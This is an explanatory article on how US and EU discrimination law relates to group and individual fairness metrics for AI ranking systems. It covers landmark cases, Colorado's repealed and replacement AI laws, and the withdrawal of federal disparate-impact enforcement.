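# Discrimination Law and Group Fairness Metrics: Judging AI Ranking Systems

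## Discrimination law, fairness metrics and ranking systems

Discrimination law restricts how employers, lenders, landlords and others may treat people who differ in race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. People who share one of these characteristics form a protected group. A group fairness metric is a statistic that compares a system's outcomes or errors between such groups, for example the share of women and the share of men whom a hiring tool recommends. Both the law and the metrics are relevant when software ranks people, such as job applicants for a recruiter, borrowers for a bank, or the possible audience for an advertisement. Engineers usually check these systems with metrics, but courts judge them under statutes and precedents that are mostly decades older than the software, and it takes some care to work out when a metric is relevant to the legal question.

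### Griggs v. Duke Power

US lawyers divide discrimination into two kinds, and Duke Power's Dan River plant in North Carolina provided examples of both. The first kind, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Until 1965, the plant employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any of the four operating departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, made this unlawful when it took effect on 2 July 1965.

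On the same day, the company began requiring a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests from new employees who wanted to work anywhere except Labor. A few months later, it let existing workers without a diploma transfer out of Labor if they passed the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so the tests alone would have screened out about half of all graduates. White and Black workers faced the same requirements. Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees took the company to the Supreme Court.

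In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Black employees who had challenged the company's diploma and test requirements. The justices did not dispute the lower courts' finding that the company had no intention to discriminate; it had paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to high school. But they held that good intentions were not enough. A practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance. "The touchstone is business necessity," Chief Justice Burger wrote. A vice president testified that Duke Power had adopted the requirements on a general judgment that they would improve the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. Employees who had neither finished high school nor taken the tests were performing satisfactorily in the departments where the requirements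 applied.

This second kind of discrimination is disparate impact: unjustified disadvantage to a protected group from a neutral practice.

The statistics in *Griggs* were thin by the standards of a modern fairness audit. A footnote in the opinion reports that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had completed high school, according to the 1960 census. It also cites an earlier case in which 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the two Duke Power used. Neither pair of figures described Duke Power's own workers. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives what auditors call an impact ratio, here about 0.35 for the diploma and 0.10 for the tests, both far below the 0.8 that US agencies later adopted as a rule of thumb. But the justices wrote that Congress had meant to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers",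 not to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, so the gap alone did not make the requirements unlawful. Duke Power might have won on the same figures if it had shown that the tests picked out better coal handlers.

### The three steps of a US case

Congress wrote disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, publishes the text as *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. The claimant must first show that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. This alternative must serve the employer's purpose equally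 well with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a retailer's software scores applicants for warehouse jobs and passes the top fifth to a recruiter, and few of those who get through are women. The claimant must first tie that gap to the scoring, rather than to where the retailer advertised or what the recruiter chose. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the better jobs went to white workers. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Court refused to infer discrimination from that contrast alone and required the workers to identify the specific practice behind it. The 1991 amendment kept the requirement, except that a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant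 shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

At the second step, the retailer needs evidence that the scores relate to warehouse work. Congress did overrule *Wards Cove* on this point. That case had left the claimant with the burden of persuasion on justification, but since 1991 the employer has carried that burden. At the third step, the claimant might show that the software predicts just as well without, say, a penalty for gaps in employment history.

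Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so how much an employer must show at the second step is open to argument. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that employers should have to show very little, and it regards the EEOC's older guidelines as unconstitutional. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) reported that the Office's opinion changes neither Title VII nor the right of private claimants to sue. Business necessity is a defence only to disparate impact claims, so an employer who discriminates on purpose cannot plead it.

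### The European test

EU law has a similar pair of concepts, called direct and indirect discrimination. Directive 2000/43/EC defines them for racial and ethnic origin, and the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes the definitions in full in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). Direct discrimination occurs where one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of some origin at a "particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary". According to the legal scholar Erica Howard, the main EU equality directives share these definitions, so they also cover characteristics such as religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

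Direct discrimination is close to disparate treatment and indirect discrimination is close to disparate impact, but the concepts don't match exactly. The European definition has no separate third step. Courts instead consider alternatives when they assess the justification, since it is hard to call a measure necessary if a milder one would do. The definition also covers a practice that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, which leaves room for a claim before anyone has collected outcome data. It sets no numerical threshold, so the court decides how large a disadvantage must be to count as "particular".

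### Group fairness metrics

The metrics come from machine learning, where researchers wanted conditions they could compute and, if necessary, build into a model. Carey and Wu (2022) collect dozens of them in *The Fairness Field Guide*, and most are variations on a few ideas. Let S be a person's group, with a and b as two of the groups. Let Ŷ be the system's decision, where 1 is favourable. Let Y be the true value the system is meant to predict, where 1 means the person would do the job well or repay the loan.

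Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same selection rate, which is the share of a group's candidates who receive the favourable outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)

Demographic parity is the metric closest to the statistics in *Griggs*, and the impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's. It is practical because it can be calculated without knowing the true outcome, Y. But because it ignores Y, an employer could pass by choosing carefully among the men and picking women at random at the same rate.

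Equal opportunity looks only at people who deserve the favourable outcome, and holds when the system finds the same share of them in each group (equal true positive rates):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

Equalized odds is stricter. It adds the matching condition for people who do not deserve the favourable outcome, so that false positive rates are equal as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = b)

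Predictive parity turns the condition around. It starts from the people whom the system selected and holds when the same share of them turns out well in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, S = b)

Calibration extends this idea to systems that give a score R instead of a yes or no. At every score r, the same share of each group should turn out well:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = b)

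In the strict version, that share also equals the score, so 90% of the borrowers in each group with a score of 0.9 repay.

All of these metrics except demographic parity depend on Y, which is often a stand-in for what the system is meant to measure. Carey and Wu describe a health-care tool, used on roughly 200 million people a year in the United States, that used patients' expected medical costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care tends to cost less at the same level of illness. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the tool picked for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues, who uncovered the problem in 2019, calculated that the figure would be 46.5% without the bias. An auditor who treated cost as the true measure of illness could compute every metric above without noticing this bias.

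### Why the metrics conflict

A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom Y = 1. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, several of these conditions cannot all hold at once. This follows from arithmetic, as an invented example can show.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 50 in group a and 20 in group b would do the job well. A system selects 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the others in both groups, so equalized odds holds exactly. It selects 40 good candidates and 10 others from group a, and 16 good candidates and 16 others from group b. Predictive parity fails because 80% of the people selected from group a will do well, compared with 50% of those selected from group b. Demographic parity also fails because the selection rates are 50% and 32%.

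The employer could repair predictive parity by being stricter with group b, and accepting only 4 of its weaker candidates instead of 16. Then 80% of those selected do well in both groups. But now an unsuitable applicant from group b has a 5% chance of selection against 20% in group a, and equalized odds is gone. In general, for a group with base rate p, true positive rate T and false positive rate F, the share of selected people who turn out well is

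pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Equalized odds requires T and F to be the same across groups, so if p differs between groups, the result must differ too, unless the system selects no unsuitable people. Demographic parity is even more demanding. Even a perfect system would fail it, because it would select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other.

Researchers met the problem in a public argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) puts the false positive rate for Black defendants at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Other researchers replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both sides were right about their own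 metric. Later proofs, which Carey and Wu summarise, showed that a similar conflict holds for scores in general. A calibrated score can have the same average across groups among people who reoffend, and also among people who do not, only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Somebody therefore has to choose a metric on grounds other than mathematics.

### Individual fairness

Every group metric is an average, and a system can satisfy an average while treating particular people absurdly. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a condition on pairs of people instead: similar people should receive similar treatment, whatever their group. In the formal version, as Pitoura and colleagues set it out, a classifier M gives each person v a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of an interview. A distance d(v, u) measures how different two people are for the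 task at hand, and a second distance D measures how different their chances are. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair,

D(M(v), M(u)) ≤ d(v, u)

Two applicants who are almost alike must therefore have almost the same chances.

Nearly everything hangs on d. Two people may be alike for the purpose of college admission and quite unlike for the purpose of a loan, so each task needs its own measure. The proposal was that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, in public and open to revision. That is a lot to ask, and a bad d can hide precisely what a disparate impact claim is about. If the only thing that counts as a difference between two workers is their score on the Wonderlic test, then Duke Power treated identical workers identically. (Workers one point either side of the pass mark would have a complaint, but it would have nothing to do with race.)

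The legal concept closest to individual fairness is direct discrimination, which also compares one person with another in a comparable situation. But a claimant alleging direct discrimination must connect the difference in treatment to a protected characteristic. Individual fairness has no such requirement, so an arbitrary difference in treatment between two white men would violate it.

### What changes when a system ranks

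The definitions so far assume a separate decision about each person. A ranking system instead orders a set of candidates, usually by a score, which may come from a simple formula or from a model that predicts success from past cases. Often only the first k places, called the top-k, matter.

*Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives an example in which four men and four women apply to a university. An admissions officer adds up each applicant's school grades and two test scores and will interview the top four. In score order the list runs man, man, woman, man, woman, woman, man, woman, so three men and one woman get interviews. Suppose the officer wants women to have half of the interviews, in line with their share of the applicants. The smallest change is to move the woman in fifth place, who has 8 points, above the man in fourth, who has 10 and would lose his interview.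 With a yes-or-no classifier, the officer could have approved both, because one applicant's result does not depend on another's. In a ranking, places are limited, and moving one applicant up moves at least one other down.

The size of the gap also depends on k, the number of places the reader considers. In the original list, the top two places include none of the women. The top four include one in four of the women and three in four of the men, and the top six include equal shares of both groups. The same list therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly at k = 6 but falls far short of it at k = 2 and k = 4.

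Order matters even within the top-k, because people pay the most attention to the first few places. One common formula gives place i a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), so fourth place gets about 43% of the weight of first. Exposure and other metrics made for rankings are designed to measure this attention. In the university case, the officer interviews in ranked order and might therefore want women to have their share of the top places wherever the list is cut off. That would also mean putting the woman in third place above the man in second.

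A ranking is often advice, and a person who may or may not follow it closely then decides whom to interview or admit. A metric computed on the list leaves out that person's decisions, while a metric computed on final admissions combines their effects with those of the ranking. A Title VII claimant then faces the *Wards Cove* problem again, that of identifying whether the ranking or the human choice caused the gap. The exception for processes that cannot be separated might plausibly cover a recruiter who scrolls down a scored list and picks by feel, but that would depend on the evidence.

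### A number and a legal finding

A fairness metric is a number about a set of outcomes, while a finding of discrimination is a judgment about what caused those outcomes, in what setting, and whether there was a good enough reason. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), a project that brought lawyers and computer scientists together with the European job platform InfoJobs, explains that a court applying EU law may therefore find a system discriminatory even if it looks fair on a given metric. The court may also accept a real disadvantage as lawful if the practice has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The paper still recommends that companies compute metrics to spot risk.

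The same holds in the United States. Two employers might each use a ranking tool with an impact ratio of 0.64, as in the invented example above. One can show that its tool's scores predict job performance, and no claimant can find a better tool. The other bought its tool on the basis of a sales pitch. Under *Griggs* and the 1991 amendment, the first employer should win and the second should lose, even though their ratios are the same. A third employer has a ratio of exactly 1, but a manager there removed an applicant from the list because she was Black. She has a disparate treatment claim that no group metric would have revealed.

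## Why regulation defines fairness by protected groups

Title VII allows employers to reject applicants for arbitrary reasons, such as wearing brown shoes, unless the rule is a cover for excluding a group named in the statute or falls more heavily on one. The EU's equality directives also use fixed lists of characteristics. Legislators had several reasons for naming groups instead of requiring fair treatment for everyone, and some of those reasons apply better to software than others.

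### The case for comparing groups

The lists of protected groups follow the history of exclusion. Congress passed Title VII when employers like Duke Power openly kept their better jobs for white workers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 began with sex and marital status, because lenders routinely discounted a wife's income, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics two years later. Exclusion by group did more damage than an odd hiring rule, such as one about shoes, because it was widespread. An applicant with the wrong shoes could try the next employer, but a Black worker in North Carolina met the same barrier there. Software blurs this distinction somewhat, because if hundreds of employers buy the same ranking tool, a quirk in its scoring can affect the same applicant at each of them, whatever group she belongs to.

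Group statistics also help where intent is hard to prove. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), only eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black, and all eight had joined after the lawsuit began. The Supreme Court accepted those figures, together with testimony about more than 40 incidents, as proof of deliberate discrimination. A scoring model has no intentions to uncover, but an auditor can rerun it on the same application with only the applicant's sex changed, which isn't possible with a human manager. That test detects direct use of sex but misses a penalty for gaps in employment history, which can lower women's rankings just as much. To find such a penalty, the auditor has to compare results for men and women.

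Comparing outcomes between groups is also fairly easy, because an auditor who has the outcomes and each candidate's group can compute selection rates without seeing the code or deciding what makes two candidates alike. The comparison also fits existing statutes, so legislators can draw on decades of precedent instead of inventing a concept of fairness. But convenience and precedent would support any familiar rule, good or bad. The history of exclusion and the difficulty of proving intent are better reasons, because they explain why a gap between groups matters.

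### Anticlassification and antisubordination

Lawyers who agree on comparing groups still disagree about why to compare them. Under the anticlassification principle, institutions should not sort people by group, whichever group benefits. Under the antisubordination principle, they should not entrench the low position of a disadvantaged group, even through neutral rules. Owen Fiss gave an early statement of the second view in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel argued in *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2003) that the two principles are hard to separate, because concern about subordination has shaped what US courts count as a classification.

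Title VII reflects both aims. Its ban on disparate treatment protects white men as well as Black women, which fits anticlassification. Disparate impact can serve either aim, by exposing hidden intent or by removing what the *Griggs* court called "built-in headwinds" against minority groups.

The two aims lead to different metrics. In the invented example, a perfect system selects all the good candidates: 50 of 100 in group a and 20 of 100 in group b. Someone concerned with anticlassification would change each applicant's group label and nothing else, and check that no score changes. The system passes if it ignores the label and uses one cut-off for everyone, even though its impact ratio is 0.4. Calibration suits this test because a single cut-off makes most sense when a score means the same thing in both groups.

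Someone concerned with antisubordination would ask why group b has only 20 good candidates. If employers refused for years to train its members, even a perfect prediction carries that exclusion into the next round of hiring. This is a reason to favor demographic parity or, in a ranked list, giving each group attention in proportion to its share of the applicants.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds fall somewhere in between. The perfect system satisfies both because it selects every good candidate and no bad ones. These metrics protect the 20 qualified people in group b from being missed, but they treat that number as fixed.

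The disagreement matters in practice when someone wants to change a ranking. In the university example, moving a second woman into the top four might reduce women's disadvantage, but it would also take an interview from a man because of his sex. Measuring the gap is less contentious because it changes nobody's place. Critics on the anticlassification side argue that a legal duty to avoid gaps pushes companies to adjust rankings as well as measure them. The federal government made roughly this complaint about Colorado.

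### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to adopt a broad law on AI in important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of an AI system that results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The definition therefore covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The protected characteristics included race, sex, age, disability, limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status.

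The Act applied to developers, who build or substantially modify a system, and to deployers, who use it for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Any deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

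Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a gap between groups would not automatically have breached it. The Act named no fairness metric and set no threshold. In an impact assessment, a company had to analyse the risk of discrimination and report any metrics used to evaluate performance, but it chose those metrics itself. A company that did the required paperwork and followed the attorney general's rules was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

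The definition excluded a company's use of AI to test its own system for discrimination. It also excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", an exemption that put the antisubordination principle into statute.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. Lawmakers postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* summarises its free speech argument that building a model is an expressive act and that the state was forcing the company to change training data and prompts to suit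 the state's views. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that xAI also argued that terms like "algorithmic discrimination" and "reasonable care" were too vague to give fair notice, and that the diversity exemption wrote racial classifications into law.

The vagueness argument had some merit. Colorado avoided writing a new test by borrowing the word "unlawful" from existing statutes, but developers then had to work out the standard from employment cases about diploma requirements and cannery jobs.

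On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It alleged that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. Brett Shumate, a department official, objected that such laws force AI models "to produce false results". In a later opinion on Title VII, the department attacked disparate impact at the federal level.

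These arguments seem stronger against the exemption than against the duty. The exemption encouraged companies to treat people differently by group. A company could often have met the duty without doing so, for example by dropping a penalty for employment gaps that predicted nothing. The complaint about false results also depends on the original scores being true. The biased scores in the health-care tool from the previous section were false because they measured spending instead of illness.

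The Act never took effect. The attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the case was pending, and in May the legislature replaced the law. The privacy group EPIC noted that this might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. In *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Sequeira (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed Act.

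### The turn to individual rights

Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and relies on rights for the individuals they affect.

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of its own, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Internal checks | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | Three years of records |
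| Notice before a decision | To the individual where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, including the system's contribution | Description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |

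Most of the rights are not new. The 2024 Act already provided for human review, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami present it as an addition in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The larger change is that the Act no longer requires companies to look for disadvantage to a group. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the protections lost.

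The new Act covers systems whose output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the outcome, and its text includes ranking and scoring as ways of doing so. But the Colorado General Assembly excluded advertising, marketing and search. The Act therefore applies to an employer that ranks applicants but not to a platform that ranks the possible audience for a job advertisement.

Hiring software might rank an applicant 40th because of a two-year gap in her employment. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 would let her obtain her rank but not demand its correction. The gap is real, so she has no factual error to correct either. She can ask for a trained reviewer who has authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the software,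 and the reviewer might give her an interview. But neither of them would learn whether the penalty for gaps lowers women's ranks in general, because her request produces information only about her.

Individual rights help in the reverse case. If the software had confused her with a namesake who had been dismissed for theft, she could have had the record corrected. A comparison of men and women would almost certainly have missed the mistake.

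Rankings also complicate the remedy. If there are ten interviews and the reviewer gives one to an applicant who asked for a review, someone else loses that interview and may then ask for a review too.

Business groups and consumer advocates both dislike the draft rules. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that revealing a final rank or score could help people reverse-engineer a company's model. The Chamber also objects to a presumption that software influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its output and the result agreed with it. The presumption would apply even if the reviewer reached the same view independently. That objection is fair for a single decision, but several hundred decisions should show whether the reviewer ever departs from the ranking. EPIC and two other advocacy groups complained in October that deployers could use parts of the draft to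 evade responsibility.

### Discrimination liability in Colorado

SB 26-189 confirms that developers and deployers may be liable for discriminatory automated decisions under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and similar state laws. Neither using software nor complying with SB 26-189 is a defence. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it, and the system materially influenced the decision. A contract is generally void if it shifts a company's liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other party.

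Only the attorney general can enforce the rights to notice, correction and review. An individual who wants to sue must bring a claim under another law and prove discrimination by that law's test.

The law firm Goodwin expects these liability rules to restore some of what the legislature removed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that companies that cannot pass on liability by contract may test their systems for bias anyway, to show that they took care. This is plausible for a large vendor with many customers, but less clear for an employer that fears its test results will be used as evidence against it.

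California has taken a similar approach, but one exception to its rules still depends on avoiding group discrimination. The rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and apply only when software decides without meaningful human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. The exception covers tools that only assess ability for admission or hiring, if they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on it would probably want some comparison of groups to show that its tool qualifies.

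### Individual fairness as a legal standard

Individual fairness would go further than these procedural rights, because it would limit the decision itself. SB 26-189 includes a limited form of it, counting much worse prices or terms as an adverse outcome if they restrict someone's access compared with "similarly situated consumers". The Act does not define who is similarly situated, and the comparison leads only to an explanation and a chance of review.

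The US Supreme Court has tried something closer to a full standard in constitutional law. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. The Court let her claim unequal treatment as a "class of one", without belonging to any group. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), it refused to extend such claims to public employees, reasoning that employment decisions rest on many subjective, individual judgments, so any of them could become a constitutional case.

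The difference between the two cases is instructive. The village had a common yardstick, measured in feet, and hiring has none. A scoring model might seem to supply one, since it applies the same formula to everyone, but Duke Power's pass marks were just as uniform. (Both cases also concerned governments, and the constitutional guarantee does not bind private employers.)

### Ranking rules that name no group

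The EU regulates some rankings without mentioning race or sex. Its Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires online marketplaces to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and explain why those matter more than others. Search engines have a similar duty. The rules are meant to help traders who depend on a platform, such as a hotel that wants to know whether paying a higher commission would move it up the results. Platforms do not have to reveal their algorithms. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation because later laws overlap with it.

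One of those laws, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems to users. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Knowing the parameters is useful, but it does not reveal their combined effect. If a job platform disclosed that it ranks candidates by experience and recent activity, nobody could tell from this how many women reach the first page. The Act addresses protected groups elsewhere, by requiring the largest platforms to assess systemic risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

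The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, regulates how results are ranked. Under Article 6(5), companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers may not treat their own products and services more favourably in ranking than similar ones from other firms. The rule grew out of competition cases such as the one in 2017, when the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page, while the ten ordinary results on the first page drew about 95% of clicks.

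This is very close to a group fairness metric for exposure, with candidates grouped by ownership instead of sex. It suggests that such statistics can be useful wherever a ranker has a reason to favour one set of candidates, whether or not that set is a protected group. The legal protection is narrower. It covers only firms that compete with a gatekeeper, so it doesn't help job applicants, who do not compete with the company that ranks them.

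### Groups that algorithms create

In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argues that lists of protected characteristics leave out many of the groups that algorithms create. She points out that software may sort people into groups such as dog owners or video gamers, or by patterns of clicks that have no everyday name. If such a group doesn't correspond to race, sex or another listed characteristic, its members usually have no discrimination claim, even though they may be repeatedly denied jobs or loans for a reason they can't discover. Wachter proposes treating these groups as immutable in practice, since people can't change a trait they don't know they have, and protecting them on that basis.

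EU courts have been reluctant to add protected groups, even when the trait is visible. Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder, said he had lost his job because of his weight. In 2014 the Court of Justice held in his case that EU law contains no general ban on obesity discrimination, though obesity might amount to a disability in some circumstances.

The main objection to Wachter's proposal is that an open-ended duty would be impossible to carry out. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant define about 3.5 billion groups, because each fact can be yes, no or ignored. Many of those groups will do badly by chance alone. Any ranking also disadvantages the people at the bottom, and some description will always fit them. Only a lottery would give every possible group the same chance. Wachter's test covers only traits that people cannot know or control, but most of the traits in a complicated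 scoring model could still meet that condition.

Open lists can work in some settings. The equality guarantee in Canada's constitution names several characteristics but also protects analogous ones, and the Canadian Supreme Court has added citizenship, marital status and sexual orientation. Each addition took years of argument in cases against governments. A company that must test a ranking system before launch needs to know which groups to compare, and a closed list at least gives it a starting point.

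## Finding which law applies and what it requires

The groups a company must consider depend on where it operates, what it ranks people for and what part it plays in the decision. Suppose the retailer whose software scores warehouse applicants has its warehouse in Illinois, and the software company is in California. Title VII applies if the retailer has at least 15 employees. Two other federal statutes protect people aged 40 and over and people with disabilities. Illinois has its own rule on AI in employment, and California law may apply to the software company even though nobody in California applied for a job.

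Which laws apply depends on the sector. A bank that ranks borrowers has to consider the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and, if the loans are mortgages, the Fair Housing Act. A university that takes federal money falls under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin.

Role is harder to settle, because the older US statutes don't mention developers, deployers or platforms. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and sometimes to their agents. An employer that deploys a ranking tool is plainly covered, but a developer has to be somebody's agent to be covered, and a platform that chooses who sees a job advertisement may not be covered at all. The more broadly written Fair Housing Act forbids anyone from making housing unavailable because of a protected characteristic, so the same platform probably faces more legal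 risk from advertisements for flats than from advertisements for jobs.

| Law | Who must comply | Groups covered | Do effects without intent count? | Metric prescribed? | Who can enforce | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employers with 15 or more staff, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes | No, though agency guidelines use an impact ratio of 0.8 as a rule of thumb | EEOC, Justice Department, individuals | In force, but federal agencies have stopped pursuing disparate impact |
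| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employers with 20 or more staff, employment agencies, unions | People aged 40 and over | Yes, but courts disagree about job applicants | No | EEOC, individuals | In force |
| Americans with Disabilities Act (employment) | As Title VII | Disabled people | Yes | No | EEOC, Justice Department, individuals | In force |
| Title VI | Recipients of federal funds | Race, colour, national origin | Only under agency rules, where these survive | No | Funding agencies; individuals for intentional discrimination | Agencies began rescinding those rules in December 2025 |
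| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance | Disputed | No | Federal regulators, individuals | Statute in force; regulator moved in November 2025 to end the effects test |
| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, sellers, mortgage lenders and others | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, family status | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling | No | Housing department, Justice Department, individuals | Statute in force; department proposed in January 2026 to drop its own rule |
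| California employment rules | Employers with five or more staff, and their agents | Longer list than federal law | Yes | No, but testing counts as evidence | State agency, individuals | In force since October 2025 |
| New Jersey disparate impact rules | Employers, lenders, landlords, businesses open to the public | Longer list than federal law | Yes | No | State agency, individuals | In force since December 2025 |
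| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Employers | Longer list than federal law | Yes | No | State agency, individuals | In force since January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring tools | Sex, race and ethnicity | Requires an audit, doesn't forbid a gap | Yes, impact ratios | City agency | In force |
| EU equality directives | Employers; for race and sex, also providers of goods and services | Race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | Individuals, equality bodies | In force through national law |
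| EU AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Those protected by other EU law | Requires checks for bias | No | National market surveillance authorities | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Employers, service providers, public bodies | Nine characteristics | Yes | No | Individuals, Equality and Human Rights Commission | In force |

Only the New York City law prescribes a fairness metric, and it doesn't forbid a bad result.

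The Americans with Disabilities Act relies least on group metrics. It restricts tests that screen out "an individual with a disability" as well as tests that screen out disabled people as a class. A single applicant who can't complete a timed puzzle with a screen reader may therefore have a claim without comparing selection rates.

### The federal withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* described it as directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. An executive order can tell agencies which cases to bring, but it can't amend a statute. The order also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact, and the Justice Department later pursued the issue in Colorado.

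In September 2025, the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close every pending charge that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers must file a charge with the agency before they can sue under Title VII, and when the agency closes a charge, they receive a notice that lets them go to court. The claimants could therefore still sue, but they lost an investigator who could demand the employer's records at no cost to them. That loss is serious for an applicant whom a ranking tool has placed 400th, because she knows about her own rejection but nothing about anyone else's.

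On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department followed with a rule that removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, and other agencies made similar changes through July 2026. These rescissions have a greater effect than the EEOC's decision because disparate impact was never in the Title VI statute, only in agency rules. Private individuals have had no right to enforce those rules in court since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so once an agency deletes its rule, nobody can bring the claim. A rejected applicant to a university that ranks candidates by software can still sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination, but not over a neutral formula that produces disproportionate results.

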